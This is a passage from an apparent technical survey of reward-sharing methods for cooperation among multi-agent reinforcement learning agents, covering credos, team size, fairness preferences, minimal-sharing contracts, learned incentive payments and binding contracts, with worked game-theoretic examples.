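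Sharing reward within a team helps an agent discover useful work that earns nothing directly. Suppose an environment has two rooms. In the first, an agent can flip a switch, which earns nothing. In the second, an agent collects a reward *r*, but only if someone has flipped the switch since the last collection. An agent on its own gets no immediate reward for flipping the switch and may never learn to do it. In a team of *n* agents that share reward equally, an agent at the switch receives at least *r*/*n* whenever a teammate is collecting at the same moment, which happens more often in larger teams. Cleaning the river in Cleanup is also useful work that earns nothing directly. The theorem proves only that environments with this property exist.

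The drawback of sharing reward is that each agent's reward becomes less informative. As a team grows, its average reward approaches a constant, whatever any single agent does. Radke and colleagues prove that the information in the reward falls to zero as team size goes to infinity. Even in a finite team, learning can fail once the signal is too weak for an agent to tell good actions from bad ones.

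The two effects imply that an intermediate team size is best. The theory doesn't determine that size, which depends on how much information agents need in a particular environment, so the researchers trained single teams of different sizes. In a four-room version of the switch example, a lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. Larger teams strayed further from the best behaviour, visiting the switch too often and collecting too rarely. In Cleanup, teams of two and four had the highest average rewards, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch of river. Teams of two to four also did best in Neural MMO, a larger foraging game where agents need both food and water.

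The Cleanup results probably make large teams look worse than they are. The orchard stayed the same size as the team grew, so the average reward per agent would eventually fall even if the agents coordinated perfectly. The duplicated cleaning is better evidence against large teams, because it shows agents wasting effort that a smaller team put to use.

Radke and colleagues add that agents which learn independently may never find the best joint behaviour, even with unlimited computation. Longer training alone may therefore not close the gap between full and partial sharing. Better credit assignment might, but rival developers who train their agents separately cannot use most methods for it. Sharing reward less widely could remain useful to them even after developers who control a whole group no longer need it.

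### Agents that adjust their own credos

The best credo varies with the environment, and finding it by trial and error takes a lot of computation. If each of six agents can have any of 21 credos, there are nearly 86 million combinations. *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) instead has agents learn their credos during training. It builds on *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, which describes the method in more detail.

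Each agent has two learning systems. A behaviour policy decides how the agent moves, cleans and picks, and a credo policy decides how much it shares. In Cleanup, they work as follows:

1. Every agent starts with a credo of ⟨0, 0, 1⟩, so the population shares fully.
2. The behaviour policies play 96 episodes, and each learns to maximise its agent's reward under the current credo.
3. Each credo policy receives its agent's average reward over those episodes, after sharing, and updates its estimate of how good its recent choice was.
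4. It then moves 0.2 of weight from one part of the credo to another, or leaves the credo alone. It usually takes the option it rates highest, but 20% of the time it explores.
5. The behaviour policies play another 96 episodes with the new credos, and the cycle repeats.

Over the 340 million steps of the 2025 experiment, each agent could adjust its credo about 3,500 times. The credo affects the behaviour policy only by changing which actions earn reward, because the policy never observes the credo itself.

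Agents with different credos need a different reward formula, because the simple averages would no longer pay out exactly what the group earned. In the new formula, each agent pays part of its reward into a team pool and part into a system pool, then draws from each pool in proportion to its own weight:

$$R_i^{cr} = \psi_i R_i + \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_{j \in T}\phi_j}\sum_{j \in T}\phi_j R_j + \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_{j}\omega_j}\sum_{j}\omega_j R_j$$

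In a team of two, for example, a picker might get a reward of 10 and a cleaner nothing. The picker has a team weight of 0.2 and keeps the rest for itself, while the cleaner has a team weight of 0.8. The picker puts 2 into the pool. The cleaner gets four fifths of that, or 1.6, and the picker gets back 0.4. They end with 8.4 and 1.6, which still add up to 10.

In the 2023 experiment, populations that adjusted their credos earned a reward of 320 per agent, 21% more than the 264 earned by populations that shared fully throughout. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* describes one run in which the agents first settled on three cleaners and three pickers. During the second half of training, one cleaner switched to picking, which produced the better arrangement of two cleaners and four pickers. Before the switch, that agent had for a time put more weight on itself and its team.

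Tilbury and Radke found a larger gain of 34.2% over populations that stayed at full sharing. Agents with fixed team-only sharing still earned slightly more, but the self-adjusting agents had more equal rewards. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch, keeping their credos fixed at those the first population had learned. These agents earned slightly more than those with team-only sharing, and their rewards were much more equal. The learned credos were therefore useful even when they didn't change during training.

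The method relaxes the earlier assumption that all agents have one fixed credo, but it still requires every agent to follow the same pooling rule. It can also reward agents for not sharing. In the example above, the picker would immediately earn more by cutting its team weight to zero, and its credo policy learns from that reward. The agents kept sharing in these experiments, perhaps because the cleaners would otherwise stop cleaning. It is uncertain whether they would keep sharing with longer training or a better optimiser.

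### Combining altruism with fairness

A credo adds rewards together, so an agent that puts all its weight on the system is indifferent to how the total is divided. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, changed the formula so that a more equal division counts for more. For two agents with positive earnings, it is

$$u = \left(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

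Here α is the weight on the agent's own earnings, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, so if α = 0.5, a split of 10 each and a split of 20 and 0 are both worth 10 to the agent. At ρ = 0.5, the equal split is still worth 10, but the unequal one is worth only 5.

Wei and colleagues apply the formula to each agent's future reward instead of its reward at a single step. Otherwise, agents that take turns would look unequal at every step, even if they ended up with the same amount.

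Two agents played a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Over ten runs, agents with the new formula earned a combined reward of 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for agents on a common reward. With the new formula, both agents did substantial cleaning in nine of the ten runs. Under a common reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run and the other picked nearly all the apples. The equality score was 0.77 with the new formula and 0.06 with the common reward.

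Agents given the common reward again did worse on the quantity they were trying to maximise, so this gain too reflects a failure of learning. The best setting in Cleanup, α = 0.3, gave more weight to the other agent's earnings than to the agent's own, so the result doesn't show that agents should be more selfish. The experiment challenges the idea that groups always benefit from specialised roles, because these two agents did best when both cleaned, whereas Radke and colleagues' six agents did best with full-time cleaners.

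The method also beat a common reward in Harvest, by 0.72 to 0.58, but that comparison used a single random seed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that noise from other agents' rewards slows learning here too, and that their agents tended not to punish free-riders.

### Sharing without seeing the other agents' rewards

All of these methods require information about the other agents' rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. They had each agent estimate the others' rewards from what it could observe. An agent first learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same prediction to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place.

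The agents learned to cooperate in Cleanup, in Harvest and in a game where some agents must pull a costly lever so that others can leave. In Cleanup, inequality-averse agents earned more in total when they used estimates than when they saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards had the highest total, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent.

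The method removes one obstacle for rival developers but leaves others. During training, each agent still needs the other agents' observations and actions, which competitors may be just as unwilling to provide. The main experiments also gave every agent the same reward for the same event. If a delivery company values speed and a passenger values comfort, an agent that puts itself in the other's place will estimate what it would want there, which may be quite different from what the other party wants.

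## The case for sharing only as much as cooperation needs

Agents from different developers have to guess at one another's rewards when those rewards aren't linked. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a contract in which self-interested parties agree, before they interact, to exchange a fixed share of their future rewards. Each party then gains when the others do well, so it has a selfish reason to help them. The parties should exchange only the smallest share that makes cooperation each one's best choice.

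One of their examples is a village that logs a shared forest. If a contract makes each villager share part of the wood he cuts with the others, cutting an extra tree earns him less. A healthy forest is also worth more to him, because he gets part of everyone else's future harvest. The contract covers only earnings, not what villagers do, so nobody has to define sustainable logging for every situation. Such a contract could also work between strangers who meet only once, because it doesn't rely on reputation or punishment.

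Like any reward transfer, the scheme needs a common currency and a binding agreement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a chip-trading game in which agents can commit in advance to share rewards, and software enforces the terms when the game ends.

### How much an agent can keep

Suppose that each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent *i* ends up with

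$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Agents share nothing at *s* = 1, while at *s* = 1/*n* they all receive a common reward equal to the group's average. The symmetrical self-interest level, *s*\*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

In the two-choice game, cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives the other agent *b*. Under the contract, the cooperator bears only *s* of the cost and receives 1 − *s* of the benefit. It does better by cooperating if

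$$(1-s)\,b > s\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the bound is 5/6. If both agents keep 80% of their earnings and exchange the rest, an agent facing a cooperator earns 4 by cooperating and 3.8 by defecting. An agent facing a defector earns 0.2 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. At exactly 5/6 an agent would be indifferent, so the agents have to exchange slightly more than a sixth of their earnings, whereas a common reward would require them to exchange half.

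The credo model gives the same bound. Radke and colleagues worked out when cooperation benefits an agent that divides its weight between itself (ψ) and the system (ω). In this game the condition is ω(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ ψ*c*, so ψ can be as high as 2/3. The remaining third goes to the average of the two agents' rewards, and half of that average is the agent's own. Its total weight on itself is therefore 2/3 + 1/6, or 5/6.

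As the cost of cooperating rises, agents have to share more. The bound falls to 5/7 at *c* = 2 and 5/8 at *c* = 3. It approaches one half as the cost approaches the benefit, but it can't fall below that while the game is a social dilemma, because a common reward always makes cooperation the best choice in such a game.

The effect of group size depends on how the benefit of cooperating is distributed. If an agent that cooperates gives *b* to every other agent, the total benefit grows with the group and the bound stays at *b*/(*b* + *c*). If the other agents split *b* between them, the bound is *b*/(*b* + *c*(*n* − 1)), which falls towards zero as the group size *n* grows.

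A public goods game is a common model of the second kind of problem. Each of *n* players can pay a dollar into a pot. The pot grows by a factor of *k*, which is more than 1 but less than *n*, and the players split it equally. A player who pays in a dollar gets back only *k*/*n* dollars, so a selfish player pays nothing. Under the contract, paying in the dollar costs that player only *s* dollars. The player still gains *k*/*n* dollars, because the exchange doesn't change a gain that all players share equally. The player therefore contributes if *s* < *k*/*n*.

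The table gives the largest share that agents can keep in each case:

| Agents | Under a common reward | Cooperating gives 5 to every other agent | The others split 5 | Public good, *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In the public goods game, where contributions are multiplied by *k*, agents that share only as much as cooperation needs can keep *k* times as much of their own earnings as they could under a common reward. This may still be very little. With twenty agents and a *k* of 1.5, each would have to give away 92.5% of its earnings, compared with 95% under a common reward.

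Agents may also cooperate partially. In a 2025 follow-up, Willis and colleagues consider *n* players contributing to a pot that multiplies the first part of each contribution by *k*₁ and the rest by a smaller *k*₂. Players who keep between *k*₂/*n* and *k*₁/*n* of their reward contribute only the first part. With four players and multipliers of 3 and 2, that range is 50% to 75%.

### The older selfishness level

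In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask how much players need to care about the group. They add a fraction α of the group's total reward to each player's own reward. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium.

In the two-choice game, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 + 8α by cooperating and 5 + 4α by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 1/4. This threshold is the defector's gain (1) divided by the group's loss (4). Apt and Schäfer prove that such ratios determine the selfishness level in general.

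A selfishness level of α = 1/4 converts to a self-interest level of 5/6. At this α, a player gives its own reward a weight of 1.25, because its reward also counts in the total, and the other player's reward a weight of 0.25. Dividing both by their sum, 1.5, gives 5/6 and 1/6. The two names are easy to confuse because a high selfishness level means that players must share a lot, while a high self-interest level means that they can share little.

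The two measures can also differ for large groups. When cooperating gives *b* to every other player, the selfishness level is *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*). With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, it drops from 1/4 for two players to 1/29 for seven, and Apt and Schäfer conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows. But a player at α = 1/29 in the larger group puts exactly 5/6 of its weight on itself, the same share as a player at α = 1/4 in the pair, because it cares less about each of the others but there are more of them. In a public goods game the selfishness level rises with group size, so cooperation gets harder by both measures.

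Willis and colleagues also set a stricter standard, that cooperating be each player's best choice whatever the others do. Apt and Schäfer only require the best outcome to be an equilibrium, so a player may cooperate because it expects the others to. In one stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each, a lone hunter earns nothing, and a forager earns 3 if its partner hunts and 1 if it doesn't. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. But a player that doubts its partner will hunt will forage too. For hunting to be the best choice whatever the partner does, each player can keep at most two thirds of its reward. The stricter standard suits agents whose developers don't know or trust each other.

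Sometimes no finite α is enough. In one model of a shared resource, each player chooses how much to take, and each unit is worth less as the total taken rises. The total reward is highest when the players together take half of the resource. If one player then takes slightly more, its own gain is roughly proportional to the extra amount, while the group's loss is proportional to the square of that amount. The ratio of gain to loss therefore grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so the selfishness level is infinite.

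Suppose seven players draw on a shared resource, and each takes the same amount in equilibrium. If they are purely selfish, they achieve 44% of the highest possible total reward. If each counts its own reward twice as heavily as any other player's, they achieve 93%. Players who could accept a little overuse would therefore not need to share reward fully.

### Sharing more with some agents than with others

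Equal exchange is wasteful if an agent's reward depends on only a few of the others. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with two three-player games. In both, a player gains 1 by defecting, and its cooperation creates a benefit of 3. In the first game, the other two players split the benefit, and in the second, it all goes to the next player in a circle.

With equal exchange, players in either game can keep up to 3/5 of their rewards and give 1/5 to each of the others. But in the circle, half of what a player gives goes to someone whose choices never affect the giver's own reward. Suppose each player instead gives 1/4 of its reward to the player whose cooperation benefits it, and nothing to the third. A player that cooperates then gives up 3/4 of the 1 it could have gained, and receives 1/4 of the 3 that its cooperation produces, which is also 3/4. Players in the circle can therefore keep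 up to 3/4 of their rewards. In the game where the benefit is split, unequal transfers don't raise the limit above 3/5.

The general self-interest level is the largest minimum share that players can keep under such an arrangement. In a circle it stays at 3/4 however many players join. With seven players, equal exchange would let each keep only a third.

The advantage also holds when every player affects every other, as long as nearby players matter most. In another game, players stand in a ring and the effect of an action halves with each step of distance. In a very large ring, players can keep 3/7 of their rewards and give 2/7 to each neighbour. They don't have to share rewards with distant players, because those players' own neighbours already give them enough reason to cooperate.

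To find the best transfers in an arbitrary game, Willis and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The programme searches over a table **T**, whose entry *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of player *i*'s reward that goes to player *j*:

1. It sets up a number *z* to maximise and requires every player to keep at least *z*.
2. It requires each player's shares to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one, so no reward appears or vanishes.
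3. For every player and every combination of the others' choices, it compares what the player would receive after transfers by cooperating and by defecting, and requires cooperation to be at least as good.
4. It solves for the **T** with the largest *z*.

In a three-player game with irregular payoffs, equal exchange let players keep 36.4% of their own reward, barely more than under a common reward. The programme found transfers that let them keep 48.7%.

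The method is practical only for small groups, because step 3 produces *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, which is 12 for three players and over a million for seventeen. On a laptop, the calculation took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen, roughly tripling with each added player. At that rate, thirty players would take about four years.

The programme also leaves open how to divide the gains. Suppose that one player, a tycoon, deals with six others who don't affect one another. The tycoon has to give each of them enough reason to cooperate, so it can keep only a third of its reward and gives a ninth to each. Each of the six can also keep at most a third of its own reward, but it has to give the tycoon only a ninth. The remaining five ninths can go to any other player, so a contract could give the tycoon all of that share or none of it.

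Similar trouble arises when one party has more at stake. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player's rewards are three times the other's, mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. The programme's solution turns this into 6 and 6. The richer player still does better than under mutual defection, where it gets 3, but it might reasonably object. Willis and colleagues suggest a neutral "lawyer" who collects any surplus and distributes it only to players who cooperated. With one rule for dividing the surplus, the players would end with 8 and 4. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) instead builds fairness into the goal. It changes Apt and Schäfer's altruistic games to use proportional fairness, which favours outcomes in which nobody is left with very little.

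Contracts also have to assign roles when the best outcome requires players to behave differently. In one example, three players earn the highest total when exactly two cooperate. Equal exchange can make all three such arrangements equilibria, but it can't determine who defects because it treats the players alike. Unequal transfers can, if the players choose the defector in advance, but each player can then keep only 3/11 of its own reward. Cleanup may pose a similar problem, since Radke and colleagues' six agents did best when two cleaned and four picked apples.

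### Estimates from learning agents

Nobody could write down the reward for every combination of behaviours in Cleanup or Harvest, so the level of sharing cooperation needs there has to be estimated by experiment. In 2025 Willis and colleagues did this by training agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the versions of these worlds in the Melting Pot test suite.

The researchers deliberately began with selfish agents, training one alone and then adding others until there were seven, with no sharing. They then introduced equal exchange and reduced *s* in nine stages of 9,000 episodes each, from 0.77 down to a common reward at 0.14. If agents abandon selfish habits at a given *s*, cooperation at that level probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Their estimate was the largest *s* whose average total was not statistically worse than the best.

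The table shows the average total reward around the thresholds. The ratio is the weight an agent puts on its own reward divided by the weight it puts on any one other agent's.

| Share kept, *s* | Own-to-other ratio | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. (In a third world, Externality Mushrooms, sharing brought no gain, apparently because it isn't a social dilemma.)

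The Commons Harvest result is the clearer of the two, since the total nearly doubles between one stage and the next. In Clean Up the total climbs gradually, and the estimate depends on the researchers' choice to count a result as worse if its *p*-value was below 0.1. At *s* = 0.29 the *p*-value was 0.06, so the more usual cut-off of 0.05 would have moved the Clean Up estimate to the same range as Commons Harvest. Agents that kept 29% also earned 90% as much as the best group, and some principals might prefer that to giving up more of their own earnings.

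"Best" here means the best that these learners achieved. In Commons Harvest, seven agents sharing reward still collected less than a single agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that under a common reward, all seven would have gained if one had harvested as skillfully as the single agent while the other six stood idle in a corner. A better learning algorithm could therefore change the estimates.

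The Clean Up runs also show how exchange can support specialised work. Before sharing, three agents in one recorded run cleaned for a while and left once apples appeared. With sharing, one of them became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. At *s* = 0.25, such an agent receives an eighth of every apple the others pick. If the six others picked equal amounts and the group earned the 4,613 in the table, the cleaner would end with about 577 and each picker with about 673. These transfers are hypothetical because the experiment changed only the agents' training rewards.

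As a check, the researchers trained new agents that had learned the worlds alone and had no selfish group habits to overcome. Without exchanging reward, these groups never cooperated. They learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, but more slowly. They did best at the estimated level, even better than with a common reward. Willis and colleagues suspect that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent tell which of its actions produced reward.

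### Comparing the thresholds with the best credo

Radke and colleagues' best credo, ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, seems consistent with these estimates. It gives an agent's own reward 2.5 times the weight of any other agent's. The thresholds correspond to ratios of 2.5 in Commons Harvest and 2 in Clean Up, and Guo and colleagues' returns in Cleanup peaked at a ratio of 2.

The agreement is too weak to conclude that agents in such worlds should value their own reward a little over twice as much as anyone else's. Radke and colleagues varied their weights in steps of 0.2, so among credos that ignored teams, the ratios tested on either side of 2.5 were 1 and 5. A true optimum of 1.5 or 4 could also have shown up as 2.5. Jaques and colleagues, who searched a different range, found their best results in both worlds at a ratio of about 1.2.

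The figures also measure different things. The credo result is the mixture with which agents earned most, and they probably earned less under full sharing only because they learned badly. The self-interest level is meant to be the point beyond which agents gain by defecting, and that point would exist even if they learned perfectly. In the simple games, it depends on how much agents give up to cooperate and often on the size of the group, so there is no reason to expect a ratio of 2.5 in a world with fifty agents or one where agents give up less to clean. Moderate sharing was enough in these two studies, but they can't establish a general rule because both used only six or seven agents, with similar learning algorithms and closely related worlds.

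### Agents that learn whom to share with

Calculating or searching for the right share requires a central party and a lot of computation. In *D3C* ("decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise"), Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) had agents find their own reward-sharing arrangement while they learned to act.

The method aims to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of a game's worst equilibrium to the best result that coordinated players could reach. In one test case, four drivers have two routes to the same place. They split evenly, and each takes 65 minutes. If the city adds a shortcut that is faster for any single driver, all four take it, and congestion lengthens each journey to 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. A value of 1 would mean that selfish players do as well as coordinated ones.

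Gemp and colleagues describe agents in terms of losses, which are negative rewards. Each agent has weights that determine how its loss is divided among all the agents, including itself. The weights add up to one, so sharing never changes the group's total. At first each agent keeps 99% of its own loss. It then leaves the weights alone while results improve and changes them when results get worse. In the more complex worlds, an agent tries a small random change to its weights for a few training steps. If its average return falls, it shifts the weights in the opposite direction.

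In the traffic game, the drivers learned to avoid the trap and came close to the best possible times. In a five-player game of Cleanup, the agents took turns cleaning and earned more than selfish learners, both individually and in total. Agents trained on the total reward instead always split into three apple pickers and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing from apples.

The agents can also discover teams, which a developer using credos has to specify in advance. Gemp and colleagues simulated an election between two parties with two candidates each. Candidates who attack a rival in their own party hurt the party's chances in the final vote. After training, each candidate put a weight of about 0.46 each on itself and its party colleague, and only about 0.04 on each opponent. Members of the same party stopped attacking one another, but the two parties still competed.

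D3C does not search for the least sharing that produces cooperation. It includes an optional penalty for moving away from self-interest, but Gemp and colleagues switched it off in most experiments. Willis and colleagues object that the method may also miss the best outcome, because it balances reducing the group's losses against keeping transfers small. They also note that its agents did worse than fully cooperative agents in the more complex worlds. Their own contract guarantees cooperation when its assumptions hold, but someone must first work out the terms.

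Rival developers would also object that their agents can't refuse to share another agent's losses. Every agent broadcasts its rewards to the others and sets its own weights without their consent. When an agent moves some weight to another, the second agent has to bear part of the first one's losses. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that agents would need a stage at which they can negotiate and opt out to turn the method into something like a market.

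## The case for separate rewards with payments, contracts and reciprocity

Agents that can negotiate and opt out may not need to merge their rewards. On this view, agents with different owners should each keep pursuing their own reward and cooperate through means such as paying for help, signing agreements or answering defection with defection. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that training on a global reward does not scale easily to large populations, and that self-interested parties may not adopt it.

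Assuming that agents are selfish is also the cautious choice. If an arrangement puts cooperation in a selfish agent's interest, developers don't have to know how their rivals' agents were trained. But without a merged reward, agents may need to see one another's actions, have a way to enforce payments, or interact many times.

### Paying for particular actions

In 2020 Lupu and Precup gave learning agents an extra action, gifting, which sends reward to another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what the recipient gains. In the other, each agent has a fixed allowance to give away in each episode, and its gifts don't reduce its own reward. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent decides at every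 step what fraction of its reward to give each of the others.

Gifting alone does not solve a social dilemma. Suppose that in the two-choice game, where an agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 5, agent A hopes to get B to cooperate by giving it 2 afterwards. Once B has cooperated, A already has its 5 and would only lose 2 by giving the gift. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that gifting cannot change a game's equilibria. Gifting may still help in games that already have a good equilibrium, and *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses it to make learners more likely to reach one. In a chip-giving game in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), learners gradually stopped giving chips to one another. They kept giving only when the researchers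 replaced a partner with a program that returned gifts.

A payment can work if the payer learns how it changes the recipient's later behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' method, each agent has a policy for acting and a separate incentive function, which sets how much it pays each of the others for what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each receives what it earned in the game plus what the others paid it.
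2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer works out how its payments changed the others' policies and how those changes affected its own earnings in the game. It then adjusts its payments to raise those earnings, less a charge for what it pays.

In the two-choice game, B learns to cooperate if A pays it more than 1 extra for cooperating. B's cooperation is worth 5 to A, so any payment between 1 and 5 leaves both better off than if B defects.

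The payer has to observe the other agents' actions, know that they learn by reinforcement, and have a model of how they learn. It can either access their policies directly or estimate those policies from the agents' observations, actions and rewards. Recipients can't refuse a payment.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Over 20 runs with the method, pairs that needed one lever-puller came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three that needed two came close to their best possible total of 8. Selfish learners without payments ended with negative totals. Learners that treated paying as an ordinary action succeeded only sometimes, because the benefit of a payment appears in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from it.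 In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner.

A payer can also use the method to its own advantage. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with a plain learner in a prisoner's dilemma, the payer defected and the learner cooperated. Their total from the game was close to −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated.

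### Who funds the payments

A common objection to peer incentives is that agents often receive payments that no one gives up. Yang and colleagues multiply the charge for paying by a weight, which was 1 in Escape Room, 0.0001 in Cleanup and zero in the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents in the two-choice game pay each other 2 for cooperating and neither is charged, mutual cooperation gives each agent 6, for a total of 12, although the game produced only 8. This does no harm if the payments exist only in training, but if companies paid each other, someone would have to supply the other 4.

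Yang and colleagues reply that a heavy charge drives payments to zero before the agents can learn what the payments achieve. That explains the low weights, but it doesn't show that the agents could afford the payments. A better reply is that affordable payments exist, since A can pay B the full 2 and still gain 3. The best evidence that agents can find such payments comes from Escape Room, where the method charged agents the full amount of what they paid.

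Payments of a fixed size have another weakness, which is that they stop working when the stakes change. An earlier method called MATE has agents exchange tokens of a set value. In the two-choice game a token must be worth at least 1 to secure cooperation, and if every reward were ten times larger, it would have to be worth at least 10. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, therefore calculate the payment from the rewards themselves. Their method, DRIVE, works as follows after each step of a game:

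1. An agent for whom the step went at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The agent that sent the report adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

With two agents, a defector ends up with its victim's average reward. If the pair in the two-choice game has been cooperating, that average is about 4, so the defector gets about 4 instead of 5 and gains nothing by defecting. If the defector keeps exploiting the same victim, that average and the defector's reward both fall towards −1, while the victim's reward rises towards 5.

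Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a version of the apple-picking game Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, both DRIVE and MATE achieved high cooperation in the coin and apple games. They then changed the scale of the rewards during training. One schedule raised them steadily to five times their original size, and another shrank them to about 2%. DRIVE maintained cooperation under both schedules, while MATE did so only in Harvest under the steady increase.

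DRIVE relies on agents reporting honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send back a false difference and impose an undeserved penalty on its neighbour. The method can also change the total reward in groups of more than two. If one agent earns 5 by exploiting three neighbours whose averages are all −1, it loses 6 and each neighbour gains 6, which adds 12 to the group's total reward.

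### Contracts that bind before play

A gift fails in the two-choice game because A can change its mind after B has acted. Christoffersen and colleagues remove this problem with contracts that agents sign before they play:

1. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, depending on the state of the game and what the agents do. The rule can include a payment for signing.
2. Every other agent accepts or rejects the proposal, and a single rejection is enough to block it.
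3. If all accept, the agents still choose their actions freely, but the transfers happen automatically. Otherwise they play the original game.

Suppose a contract in the two-choice game makes a defector pay 2 to the other agent. The table compares what an agent would earn with what it would earn under the other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
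|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Contract with a fine of 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| MATE with a token worth 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DRIVE after repeated exploitation | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

Under the contract, if the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other defects, it earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Any fine above 1 would make cooperation the dominant choice. If the agents reject the contract, both defect and earn nothing, so each gains 4 by signing. The earnings would be the same if the contract instead required each agent to pay 2 when the other cooperates, so gifting differs from the contract in that agents don't commit to paying.

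Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which the agents observe everything. If the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that doesn't rely on empty threats) maximizes the agents' total reward. A common reward doesn't guarantee this, because learners who share one can settle on a poor equilibrium.

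Whoever applies the contract must know who broke the agreed pattern. This normally requires seeing every agent's action, although the resulting state may be enough if it reveals who deviated. The theorem also assumes the contract will be enforced, and enforcement is harder between rival companies.

The researchers tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents, in five runs each. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, eight agents earn 8 each if they all cooperate and 1 each if they all defect. Agents with contracts reached the best outcome. In Cleanup, a contract set a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, and the other agents funded the payment equally. In Harvest, a contract set a fine of up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

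In these larger games, agents had trouble learning which contracts to propose. They did not yet know how the group would behave under each one, so Christoffersen and colleagues first trained them under randomly chosen contracts, then let them propose and accept their own. The trained groups earned at least as much in Cleanup and Harvest as a single controller that chose every agent's action, except in two-agent Harvest, where there was so much room that selfish agents did best. The controller is a fairly weak benchmark, though, because the number of joint actions it must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents.

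Contracts with payments can also help when cooperation would leave one party worse off. In a traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 per step of delay while the cars ahead of it lose only 1, so the ambulance can pay the cars to let it pass. Some earlier contracts, including those in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, committed agents to particular actions instead. Christoffersen and colleagues object that agents would sign such a contract only if it made all of them better off without payment, so nobody would agree to clean the river.

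The proposer may keep all the gains. In the two-choice game, it can demand a payment of 4 in return for taking part, which leaves it with 8 and the other agent with 0. The other agent is then no worse off than with no contract. A developer might well refuse such terms, but the theorem assumes the proposal is a final offer. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because the group may then fall short of the highest total reward, as Christoffersen and colleagues show.

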